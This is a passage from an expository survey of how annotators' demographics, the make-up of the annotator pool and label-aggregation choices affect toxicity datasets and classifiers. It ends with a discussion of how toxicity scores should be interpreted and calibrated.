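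*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same data and finds significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). The largest of these gaps, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%.

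Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. It reduced the regional differences somewhat but didn't remove them, so people in different regions weren't just using the word "offensive" differently. The definition was short, though, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that only detailed guidelines make people much more consistent.

The country averages may not represent whole countries. Everyone had to read English well, and the sample from China, which gave the lowest ratings, was unusually concentrated between the ages of 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when Davani and colleagues left China out. Participants could also answer that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere only 2%. Some people outside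 the United States may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed instead, since it seems unlikely that Americans understood American comments less well than anyone else.

The participants also completed a questionnaire about their moral values. A person who scored one point above their country's average on "care", the concern to avoid harming others, rated comments 0.14 points higher. For "purity", the concern to avoid contamination and degradation, the difference was 0.05. The country averages for these values had no significant effect, but with only 21 countries this is weak evidence that national differences in values don't matter. The estimate for a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the estimate for individuals, but too uncertain to interpret.

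### Why the studies conflict

Studies disagree about whether men and women rate text differently. Kumar and colleagues and Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference. Maurer and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues also found none, but Suvarna and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that annotators' backgrounds matter. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, women rated anti-Black posts 0.32 standard deviations more offensive than men did. These results could all be right if men and women differ about some kinds of text but not about the average comment.

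Other conflicts probably have statistical causes. Pei and Jurgens's model has a separate term for each comment but not for each annotator, so it treats 50 ratings from one person like ratings from 50 people. A strict annotator tends to be strict throughout, so if a sample of 262 people happens to include a few very strict Black annotators, the model counts each one's strictness about 50 times as evidence about race.

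Maurer and colleagues reran the analysis with a term for each annotator. The estimated differences barely changed, but their standard errors became about 3.6 times as large.

| Difference in rating | Estimate | Standard error without annotator terms | Standard error with annotator terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with Asian | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| White compared with Asian | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
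| Hispanic compared with Asian | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Women compared with men | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

None of the differences that Pei and Jurgens had found remained significant. The size of the change makes sense. When each person gives m ratings, the standard error for a trait of that person grows by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from lasting differences between annotators. With m = 50 and a factor of 3.6, ρ is about 0.24. So about a quarter of the variation that the comments themselves don't explain comes from some people being stricter than others.

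This result doesn't rule out an effect of race. The 95% interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.1 to 0.5 points, which includes both zero and a fairly large difference. A study with 262 annotators is too small to tell which is right, however many comments each annotator rates.

The same problem probably affects the comparison in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, whose statistical model has too few terms to estimate a separate level for each of its hundreds of raters. Suvarna and colleagues also compared individual ratings using a standard test that treats them as independent. The problem is less of a risk for Kumar and colleagues' results, because they had far more participants, each of whom rated only 20 comments, and their method allows for extra variation between participants.

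Maurer and colleagues applied their main analysis, which included terms for both annotators and texts, to four datasets: D3CODE, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and the datasets of Pei and Jurgens and of Kumar and colleagues. They tested up to 19 annotator characteristics, more than 300 text features, and interactions, in which the effect of one characteristic depends on another. The method pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only the clearer ones remain.

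In Pei and Jurgens's data and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from the wording of the texts, such as the number of negative words, but several interactions also had clear effects. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the hate-speech corpus, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. A study that reported only the average effect of age could therefore get very different results depending on its mix of texts and annotators' political views.

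In D3CODE, the moral value of care was the only characteristic with a clear effect on its own in both halves of the annotator sample. Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets of Kumar and colleagues' data, and only two characteristics had such an effect in all three: whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they explain very little.

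The individual interactions are also less reliable than they may look. Maurer and colleagues searched through hundreds of possible effects in each dataset. One interaction they found, between annotators being Hindu and posts having non-standard spelling, seems to result from which annotators happened to see which posts. When they divided the D3CODE annotators into two similar halves, only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. The general finding that group differences depend on the text is well supported, but most of the specific interactions still need testing on new data.

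### The baseline, the group shift and the remainder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer another explanation for the mixed results. They write an annotator's label as a sum of three parts:

y = c(x) + δ(x, z) + ε

The label y is 1 if the annotator calls text x offensive and 0 if not. The baseline c(x) is the share of a broad pool of people who would call it offensive. The group shift δ(x, z) is how much that share differs among people with the annotator's demographic profile z. The individual remainder ε is y minus c(x) and δ(x, z), and it averages zero.

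Suppose 30% of people find a joke offensive, but 35% of people with a certain demographic profile do. The baseline is 0.30 and the shift is 0.05. If someone with this profile labels the joke offensive, the remainder, which is the part of the label that the baseline and shift don't account for, is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If they label it not offensive, the remainder is 0 − 0.35 = −0.35. Both remainders are much larger in size than the shift, so knowing a person's demographics hardly helps to predict their label.

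Averages are different. Suppose that the remainders of n annotators are independent and each has variance σ². Adding independent quantities adds their variances, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average remainder is

(σ² + σ² + … + σ²) / n² = nσ² / n² = σ² / n

The group shift doesn't shrink in this way, because everyone with the same profile has the same shift. For example, if two equally large groups have shifts of 0.05 and −0.05 around a baseline of 0.30, the variance of the shifts is 0.05² = 0.0025, and σ² averages 0.2075.

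| People averaged in each group | Variance of the average remainder | Share of variation due to the group shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2075 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.0208 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 92% |

A demographic difference can therefore be almost invisible in single labels but obvious in the averages of large groups. But the calculation assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Averaging won't remove a misunderstanding that a group shares for reasons unrelated to its demographics.

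Wang and colleagues used three datasets to measure how much annotators' demographics explain the variation among labels for the same text. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in Pei and Jurgens's data, or 1.7% in DICES, a dataset of conversations rated for safety. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

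Even so, 6.2% can reflect a substantial difference between groups. With two equal groups and a baseline of 0.50, it would mean that 62% of one group and 38% of the other found a text offensive, so the groups' majority labels would be opposite. This example is only an illustration, because the real differences in D3CODE may be spread over many countries or regions.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models predict labels better when given the annotators' demographics. The table compares models given only the text with models that were also given the annotator's profile and reasoned about its effect. Higher balanced accuracy and lower squared error are better.

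| Measure | Prompted: text only | Prompted: text and profile | Fine-tuned: text only | Fine-tuned: text and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, individual labels | 0.587 | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| Squared error, group averages | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| Squared error, averages over all annotators | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

The profiles did little to improve predictions of individual annotators' answers, but they improved predictions of the averages. This fits the variance argument, but part of the gain has a simpler explanation. A model given only the text has no basis for varying its answer between annotators. If it always gives the same yes-or-no answer, its predicted average is 0 or 1, which produces a large squared error whenever annotators are divided. Profiles make the answers vary, which could bring the predicted average closer to the true one even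 if the variation didn't reflect real demographic differences. Giving models randomly chosen profiles would help separate the two explanations.

When the models reasoned about demographics, their predicted shifts tended to match which groups were stricter overall, which is some more direct evidence that they used the profiles sensibly. They were much worse at predicting when a group would react unusually to a particular text. Only the prompted models beat chance at this, by less than four percentage points.

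The σ²/n rule also casts doubt on one of Pei and Jurgens's findings. They compared each racial group's average ratings with the original scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they inferred from this gap that the original annotators were mostly white. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings. In a sample that matched the US population, about six would come from white people and one from a Black person, so the white average contains much less individual variation. If the study's agreement of 0.29 is used as the reliability of a single rating, one rater's correlation should be about 0.64 times that of a six-person average from the same population. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.64 gives 0.42, close to the correlation Pei and Jurgens found for Black and Asian annotators, so the gap may have little to do with race.

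### Detecting a difference and changing a label

With enough ratings, researchers can detect differences between demographic groups that almost never change a gold label. The table shows how several odds ratios would affect the labelling of a comment that 30% of the comparison group would call toxic, if five people vote independently and the majority decides.

| Odds ratio | Source of the ratio | Chance that one person says "toxic" | Majority says "toxic" after replacing one of five | Majority says "toxic" after replacing all five |
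|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Comparison group | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.04 | LGBTQ pool, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* | 31% | 17% | 18% |
| 1.13 | Minority participants, Kumar and colleagues | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| 1.64 | LGBTQ+ participants, Kumar and colleagues | 41% | 19% | 34% |

Even the largest of these ratios makes little difference to the majority label when only one of the five annotators changes, because that annotator decides the label only if the other four are split two against two. Replacing all five roughly doubles the chance of a "toxic" label, from 16% to 34%.

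The effect also depends on how divided people are over a comment. With an odds ratio of 1.64, replacing all five annotators raises the chance of a "toxic" majority from 50% to 72% for a comment that divides the comparison group evenly. If only 5% of that group would call the comment toxic, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Several of these studies chose comments likely to divide people, so they probably overstate how many labels would change in an ordinary sample, where most comments are plainly harmless.

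## How the make-up of the annotator pool enters the score, and whose judgement should count

Groups of annotators differ in how they label text. The larger a group's share of the pool, the more its opinions affect the labels, and so the scores that the classifier learns from them.

### One comment and two pools

Two groups of annotators rarely differ by as much as 50 percentage points in how often they call a comment offensive, but on some comments they differ by more. In the data behind *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the five LGBTQ raters did. Another comment pointed out that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. Both comments are among the 100 largest disagreements in a set of 25,500.

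If group B makes up a share s of the pool, the expected share of "offensive" answers is 0.3(1 − s) + 0.8s. The table assumes that raters are drawn at random from the pool.

| Group B's share of the pool | Expected soft label | Majority of 5 says "offensive" | Majority of 25 says "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 16% | 2% |
| A fifth | 0.40 | 32% | 15% |
| Half | 0.55 | 59% | 69% |
| All | 0.80 | 94% | over 99% |

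When B's share of the pool rises from a fifth to a half, averaging the answers raises the label from 0.40 to 0.55. Majority voting exaggerates the change, because it gives a narrow majority the same label as a unanimous one. Hiring 25 annotators instead of five makes the gold label more stable, but also more dependent on who is in the pool.

Since a classifier's best possible score is the expected label, a model trained on soft labels should give this comment 0.40 with one pool and 0.55 with the other. A model trained on majority votes of five should give it 0.32 and 0.59 respectively. In both cases, changing the pool moves the comment across a threshold of 0.5, from unflagged to flagged, even though no individual's judgement of it has changed. More typical group differences change the score much less. With the odds ratio of 1.64 that Kumar and colleagues found for LGBTQ+ participants, the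 soft label would go from 0.32 to 0.36.

Reweighting is an attempt to repair a pool that has the wrong mix. If half of a site's users belong to group B but only a fifth of its annotators do, each B answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each A answer a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The expected weighted average is

0.8 × 0.625 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.80 = 0.55

which is the value for a half-and-half pool.

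This weighting works for thousands of answers but not for five. A random draw of five raters includes nobody from B 33% of the time (0.8⁵), leaving no B answer to weight. It includes exactly one B rater 41% of the time. That person counts for as much as the four A raters together, so the weighted label averages 0.65 if they say "offensive" and 0.15 if they don't. Weighting reduces precision even in large samples. The weighted answers are about as informative as (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted ones, where w is the weight of each answer. In this example, that is 64 for every 100 answers collected.

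A developer can avoid the problem by recruiting a fixed number of people from each group for every text, but it is cheaper to apply the weights to individual answers in the training loss. The model can then combine B's answers across many similar texts and doesn't need a B rater for each one, though it may still miss what B objects to in a text that the encoder represents much like harmless ones. Weighting can't correct for a group missing from the pool, or for a trait that the developer didn't ask annotators about.

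### What happens when the labels come from different people

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* also examines how the labels affect models trained on them. The researchers fine-tuned three BERT models on the same comments, each with soft labels from a different annotator pool, and compared them with Perspective. The table gives AUCs. The synthetic set consists of artificial sentences that name identity groups, and HateCheck is a collection of short test cases for hate-speech detectors.

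| Model | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool's | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool's | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool's | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The LGBTQ pool's model does best of the three new models on the first two sets and worst on Civil Comments. But the Civil Comments labels came from Jigsaw's ordinary crowd, so even a model that had perfectly learned a different view of toxicity would score lower there. The researchers suggest that specialised pools can make up for having less data, since Perspective learned from far more. HateCheck is the only set on which a specialised pool's model beat Perspective, and the control pool's model beat it there too, so rater identity can't be the whole explanation. The table has no error margins, which makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret.

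The researchers also tested whether harmless synthetic sentences that name a group score lower than toxic ones that don't. The control model did relatively badly for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The LGBTQ pool's model did better on all four, although only slightly for "gay". The African American pool's model did better than the control model on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer", so using annotators from one minority doesn't automatically help another.

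The largest differences between the models' scores were substantial. A comment rejecting the idea that gay marriage is a sin scored 0.52 with the control model and 0.12 with the LGBTQ pool's model. A comment listing homicides by race scored 0.18 with the control model and 0.39 with the African American pool's model. Some changes look like mistakes. A clumsily worded defence of gay people against the charge that they fail to love God rose from 0.39 to 0.73 with the LGBTQ pool's model. That model may have learned to associate religious criticism of homosexuality with toxicity without distinguishing who was criticising whom.

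Suvarna and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on labels from members of the group a post discusses, on labels from outsiders, or on a majority vote of both. They tested each version on 669 posts, with group members' labels as the gold standard.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
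| Group members | 75.2% |

The model trained on group members' labels beat the one trained on the combined vote by 0.3 percentage points, or two posts, which is no real difference. Its lead over the model trained on outsiders' labels is about 19 posts and more likely to be real. Even so, training on outsiders' labels produced eight of the eleven percentage points gained, on a test that favoured the model trained on group members. Apparently, a model can learn most of what it needs to know about these posts from either group's labels.

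Annotators' opinions of a group could also affect how they label posts about it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 Americans how warm and how competent they considered a typical member of each of eight groups, such as immigrants and Muslims. The participants then labelled 56 posts about those groups from the social network Gab, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. For each additional point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale, participants applied 3% more hate-speech labels to posts about the group, which compounds to about 23% over the whole scale. Perceived warmth had no significant effect.

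The researchers used a corpus of 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained student assistants had labelled, and measured stereotypes from text, by how closely a group's name is associated with words for competence or warmth. They didn't train separate classifiers on labels from annotators with different stereotypes, which would have been the direct test. In this corpus the result for labels ran the other way, with posts about groups associated with competence *less* likely to be labelled hate speech. The assistants were mostly young, educated and liberal and had learned about the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, which may have made them more alert to it. Another possible explanation is that Gab's users wrote more hateful posts about the groups they looked down on.

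They then trained three kinds of classifier on the majority labels, 100 times each. All three wrongly flagged posts more often when the posts mentioned groups associated with low competence or warmth. One of the three was a simple word-count model with no pre-training, so the associations BERT learns in pre-training can't be the only cause. But a classifier trained on many truly hateful posts that name a group will learn to associate the name with hate, even if every label is fair. The study shows that the errors are correlated with stereotypes, but not how much of that correlation comes from the annotators.

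### Models that keep annotators apart

Combining the labels before training has another cost. Different people label different texts, so two nearly identical sentences can end up with opposite gold labels even if every annotator was consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) avoids this by giving each annotator a separate output on a shared encoder. The encoder computes the vector h as before, and annotator j has their own weights and constant:

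score_j = sigmoid(w_j · h + b_j)

The loss for annotator j covers only the texts that this person labelled, but the trained model can predict their answer to any text. In the example above, it could predict how group B's raters would label the one-third of texts that none of them saw. The developer can average the predictions, take a vote or report how far they differ. On seven tasks, this design matched or beat the baseline models, and its uncertainty estimates tracked annotators' disagreement more closely than standard estimates did.

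A separate output for each annotator needs many labels from that person, because an output computed from a vector of 768 numbers has 769 values to learn. The 18 Gab annotators contributed about 5,100 labels each, which is ample, but 20 or fewer per person is normal in crowdsourced datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each cluster its own model or output. This predicted labels better than either majority voting or separate outputs for individuals, and it took less computation to train. The clusters are based on labelling behaviour, so they don't require anyone's demographic details. But a developer who wants the labels to represent a site's users would have to find out how common each cluster is among those users, which census data don't show.

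Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses demographic details openly. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model predicts each annotator's vote from representations of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic traits. The user has to choose the composition of a jury, and the system then samples annotators who fit and combines their predicted votes. The composition has the same effect as before. For the comment in the example, a jury of ten with two members from B would be expected to cast four "offensive" votes, and an evenly split jury 5.5.

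In *When the Majority Is Wrong*, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) build the choice of whose judgement counts into the model. It first predicts which group a text may be about, then predicts how members of that group would rate it. This suits an insult with one obvious target. But if the model picks the wrong group, it predicts the ratings of people the text isn't about.

These methods assume that demographic traits help predict how people label, and researchers disagree about whether they do. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) gave each demographic group its own layer in the model, using one trait at a time. The layers didn't improve predictions over a model with no demographic information or one with random groups. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the conclusion that demographics don't explain labelling. They argue that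 a single trait gives too little information about a person and that the earlier design had too few labels per annotator. Their model uses each annotator's whole profile, including age, race, education and politics. Training also moves two annotators' representations closer together when they agree about a text and further apart when they disagree.

The table gives F1 for predicting individual labels in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and in Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, which Orlikowski and colleagues had also used.

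| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority votes | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| One output per annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and full profile | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and full profile, trained on agreement between annotators | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The gains are large, but a full profile can also identify an individual annotator. Five categories each for education, politics, age and race, three for sexuality and two each for gender and parenthood would allow 7,500 combinations, and the hate-speech data has only 2,316 annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin divided the data by text, so the same people appear in training and testing. In the hate-speech data, at most one annotator appears in the test set but not the training set. The model could learn that the one person with a certain profile is strict, without learning anything about groups. In their 2025 follow-up, Orlikowski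 and colleagues fine-tuned language models on annotators' profiles and attributed most of the improvement to recognising individuals in this way.

The toxicity data is somewhat better evidence, because 891 of its 2,656 test annotators don't appear in training. However, the model with one output per annotator is a weak comparison for these annotators, because it has no trained outputs for them. A more decisive test would permanently swap profiles between annotators. The model could still use the profiles to identify annotators, but the profiles would no longer describe them. If the improvement remained, demographics wouldn't explain it.

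This dispute doesn't matter for filling in the answers that known annotators would have given, because recognising individuals is enough for that. Predicting what a whole group would think of new texts requires real group patterns. For that task, the finding by Wang and colleagues that profiles help mainly with averages is more encouraging than the single-trait results.

### The general public and the people targeted

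A jury model leaves open who should be on the jury. Xu and Jurgens observe that researchers evaluating fairness in this field mostly report how well a model reproduces each group's labels, and seldom argue for which labels it should reproduce. The four main options are to use the judgement of the general public, the people targeted, or trained experts, or to report the distribution of judgements without choosing a single answer.

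The argument for using the general public as annotators is that a forum's rules apply to everyone who writes there, and people subject to a rule should have an equal say in it. A representative sample gives them that say at reasonable cost. On this view, the correct label is the one a cross-section of the public would choose. Many crowdsourced datasets rely on something like this argument, although few crowds are representative. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, for example, even the control pool was limited to people aged 18 to 35.

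Giving everyone an equal say can be unfair when a comment harms one group more than others. If group B is 5% of the public and the comment is about B, the expected label is 0.325, compared with 0.30 if nobody in B had been asked. The majority may also be less protective of people it thinks little of, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' survey suggests. A defender of the public standard can answer that outsiders are often more protective than group members, as Suvarna and colleagues found for posts about women and Black people, and that a site can lower its threshold if it wants to be careful. A lower threshold helps with insults that some outsiders recognise, but not with the comment about the killer's race, which none of the five control raters considered toxic.

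If the aim of measuring toxicity is to find comments that drive people out of a discussion, the most relevant opinions are those of the people likely to leave. Insults to a group fall mainly on its members, who have also had more practice in recognising them. On this reasoning, members' labels should decide whether comments about their group are toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* and Suvarna and colleagues both argue for this standard. Applying it wouldn't necessarily flag more comments. Where the African American and control pools disagreed strongly, the African American pool called 4.5% of the comments toxic and the control pool 7.2%.

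The most serious objection is that this treats individuals as representatives of a group. A Black annotator may be asked to speak for Black people in general, although people within a group differ from one another far more than the group averages differ. Suvarna and colleagues concede that group scores hide the range of individual views and the effect of belonging to several groups at once. People can also be prejudiced against their own group.

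One reply is that a group can have a claim to be consulted even if membership doesn't predict a person's opinion. A town might ask a street's residents about a new road because they will have to live with it, without assuming that they all agree. Similarly, the reason to ask gay people about an insult to gay people is that they are the ones it hurts. I find this convincing for a survey with enough people to show disagreement within the group. It is much weaker for a panel of three, as in Suvarna and colleagues' data. If 60% of a group found a comment toxic, the majority of such a panel would call it harmless 35% of the time. The reply also doesn't justify a model that infers a person's opinion from their race, since it was meant to avoid that inference.

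Someone also has to decide who the target is. A comment that accuses Muslims of hating gay people concerns both groups, and they may judge it differently. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* does not settle what to do when pools disagree. Many toxic comments are also aimed at one person for reasons unrelated to any group.

### Written policies and reported disagreement

The case for experts who apply a written policy rests on a different principle, that people should be able to find out in advance what a site forbids. They can read a published rule before they post, which they can't do with the average opinion of an unknown crowd. Applying a detailed rule consistently takes training, so trained people should produce the labels. On this view, the annotators' own opinions don't matter, and their demographics matter only if they lead annotators to misread the rule.

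Such misreadings are not rare. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites a study by Davidson and colleagues in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets associated with Black authors as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets associated with white authors. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Annotators can't learn from training what their trainers don't know. A deeper difficulty is that whoever wrote the labelling policy has already decided whose judgement counts, and high agreement between experts may make that decision look like a fact.

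Defenders of a written policy can reply that it at least lets people dispute that answer. If the policy overlooks veiled threats, a critic can point to the missing clause, whereas nobody can amend the average of a crowd's labels. This is a good reason to prefer a policy for removing posts, if the site publishes it and checks the experts' labels against those of people the posts affect.

The last option is to have no single answer. Careful readers can understand a comment the same way and still disagree about it. A gold label discards that disagreement, which some users of the data will need, and different users may reasonably want different standards. So the dataset should keep every annotator's answer, and the classifier should predict the distribution of answers. Kumar and colleagues' results support this for filters that affect only the reader who sets them. Tuning a classifier to individual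 participants improved its accuracy by 86% on average compared with a one-size-fits-all classifier. The one-size-fits-all classifier must have been poor, since accuracy can't rise by 86% from above 54%, but that is also evidence that one setting served many readers badly.

A moderator, however, must either keep or remove a post, so whoever sets the threshold makes the decision that the distribution was supposed to leave open. Worse, the distribution still depends on who is in the pool, so 0.40 and 0.55 are both accurate for the comment in the example. Some minority answers will also be mistakes, and the distribution preserves these along with the considered ones.

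Reporting the groups separately answers part of this. Someone given figures of 0.30 for A and 0.80 for B can calculate the label for any mixture of the two, or for B alone, and has to state which they chose. Separate reporting requires many more answers, because an estimate of 0.80 from five people has a standard error of 0.18. It also allows a careless or dishonest user to try several mixtures and report the most convenient one, unless they fix the choice before looking at the results.

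Whose judgement a researcher should use depends mostly on the claim they want to make. "Most Americans would find this post offensive" needs a representative sample of Americans, "this post would offend many of the women it is about" needs a sample of women, and "this post breaks the site's rules" needs people who know the rules. Individual answers to an opinion question, kept with the annotators' details, could support either of the first two claims but not the third, because nobody asked those annotators about the rules.

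### What a dataset's documentation has to show

A reader can't tell which of these claims a dataset supports unless its documentation describes the annotators. Jigsaw lists among its publications a framework for documenting datasets that covers the formulation of the task, the selection of annotators, the choice of platform, the analysis of the data, and its release and maintenance. For judging the annotator pool, a reader needs at least the following:

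- the exact question and instructions, including whether annotators gave their own view or applied a rule
- how the researchers recruited, screened, trained and paid people, and how many they excluded and why
- the number of annotators, the number of labels from each, and the number for each text
- the annotators' countries, languages, ages and genders, and whether they belong to the groups that the texts discuss
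- the rule for combining labels, including ties
- the individual labels, with a code in place of each annotator's name

The individual labels matter because the overall mix of a pool can be misleading. Even if half the pool are women, the five people who labelled a given comment may all have been men.

Schouten and colleagues set a good example by describing each of their 17 annotators. Two tables, with a row for each annotator, list age band, gender, country, native language, politics, religion, sexuality, job or course of study, and experience of toxic language, with blanks where a person gave no answer. The paper also prints every question and reports agreement separately for each language.

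This is enough for a reader to find limitations that a summary would conceal. The abstract says that native speakers labelled the test comments, but the three people who labelled the English ones list Dutch, Persian and Russian as their native languages. All three Turkish annotators are heterosexual Muslim men aged 18 to 24, so the Turkish majority label is the opinion of at least two young men with similar backgrounds. That may be acceptable for testing whether a labelling scheme works. It would be a poor basis for claims about what Turkish speakers in general find toxic. (Such detailed rows could identify people in a small department, so a larger project might publish broader categories.)

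Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, give much less information about their annotators. They relabelled three datasets with 15 categories, including hateful content, adult content and child exploitation. In the main text, they say that ten "human experts" labelled each test item and that a majority vote reduced individual bias. They describe the experts only in the appendix, as 16 men from universities in a single country. All had some training in machine learning, which does not make them experts in abuse, and most were not native speakers of English. The appendix doesn't name the country, and the only information about age is that everyone was at least 18.

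The appendix gives the pay and the consent form, and only the appendix reports that the pool was entirely male. But it also argues that gender and regional bias are minimal because the task is "objective and category-driven". Deciding what counts as hateful is hardly objective, and a majority vote among 16 similar people can't remove a bias they share. The size of the evaluation data is also unclear, because the text gives 15,063 items for validation and testing but the table of dataset sizes adds up to 10,000.

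## What a score of 0.8 means

A researcher who knows who labelled a dataset can still misread the classifier's output. People interpret a toxicity score of 0.8 in at least four ways.

| Reading | What 0.8 would mean | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 80% of people would call the text toxic | Ask many people about the text |
| Chance of a majority | A panel of annotators has an 80% chance of voting "toxic" | Ask many panels about the text |
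| Model's confidence | The model is 80% sure that the text is toxic | Check how often texts with this score are toxic |
| Severity | The text is close to the worst abuse | Ask people how bad the text is |

A score of 0.8 could mean that a panel of annotators has an 80% chance of a "toxic" majority, or that 80% of people would call the text toxic. These two readings can differ a lot. If annotators answer independently, a panel of five has an 80% chance of a "toxic" majority when 67% of people would call the text toxic. For a panel of 25, 58% of people is enough.

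The confidence reading differs most clearly from the first one at 0.5. If half the public objects to a joke, 0.5 is the correct share, and a model could in principle estimate it with very little uncertainty. Read as confidence, 0.5 means that the model rates the joke as equally likely to be toxic or not.

The least justified way to read a score of 0.8 is as a measure of severity. "You're an idiot" could rightly score 0.95 because nearly everyone finds it rude, while a veiled death threat that only half of readers recognise would score 0.5. Rieder and Skop point out that Perspective's scores don't reflect severity. Its annotators could answer "very toxic", but Jigsaw merged all the answers into one label.

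*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) treats a score as both a probability and a measure of severity. The study examined whether approval from other users encourages people on the social network Parler to post more hate, and more extreme hate. Markowitz and Taylor scored about 110 million messages with the original Detoxify model. They describe its output as the probability that a message contains toxic speech, but also as a scale from "no toxicity" to "extreme toxicity". Their examples are a call to boycott Amazon (0.10), a demand to throw some people in prison (0.51) and an insult calling a named person a lying "POS" (0.84). The insult is more obviously rude than the demand, but wanting people imprisoned is arguably worse than calling somebody a liar.

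Markowitz and Taylor counted a person's next message as toxic if it scored above 0.5. They averaged the scores over longer periods, and found that upvotes on hateful comments were associated with slightly higher average toxicity in the following week and month. An average can rise because someone writes more insults or because the insults become easier to recognise, even if none of them is more extreme, so the result is better evidence about the amount of toxic language than about its severity.

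A Detoxify user asked on its GitHub page whether the scores are probabilities or measure how toxic a text is. The reply on Unitary's page was that they are probabilities, like Perspective's. For a model trained on majority votes, a score would be the chance that most annotators would label the text toxic, but someone has to check that the scores match that chance.

### Calibration and how to measure it

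Let Y be 1 if a text is toxic and 0 if not, and let f(X) be the score of text X. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, define the calibration curve as

c(p) = E[Y | f(X) = p]

which is the share of toxic texts among those with score p. The classifier is calibrated if c(p) = p for every score it gives. To test the share-of-people reading instead, a researcher can let Y be the share of annotators who called the text toxic.

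A reliability diagram is an estimate of this curve. The researcher sorts labelled texts into bins by score, then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of toxic texts on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated classifier lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high, as in this invented sample of 1,000 comments:

| Score range | Comments | Average score | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Gap |
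|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 120 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of comments in each bin:

ECE = 0.70 × 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.35 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.098

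A researcher who trusted the scores would add them up and expect 189 toxic comments, but there are only 91.

ECE can also be low when the scores are bad. The two highest bins contribute only 0.029 to the total because few comments score that high, even though a score of 0.70 is twice the true frequency. A program that gave every comment 0.091 would have an ECE of zero on this sample but would be useless for finding toxic comments. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out.

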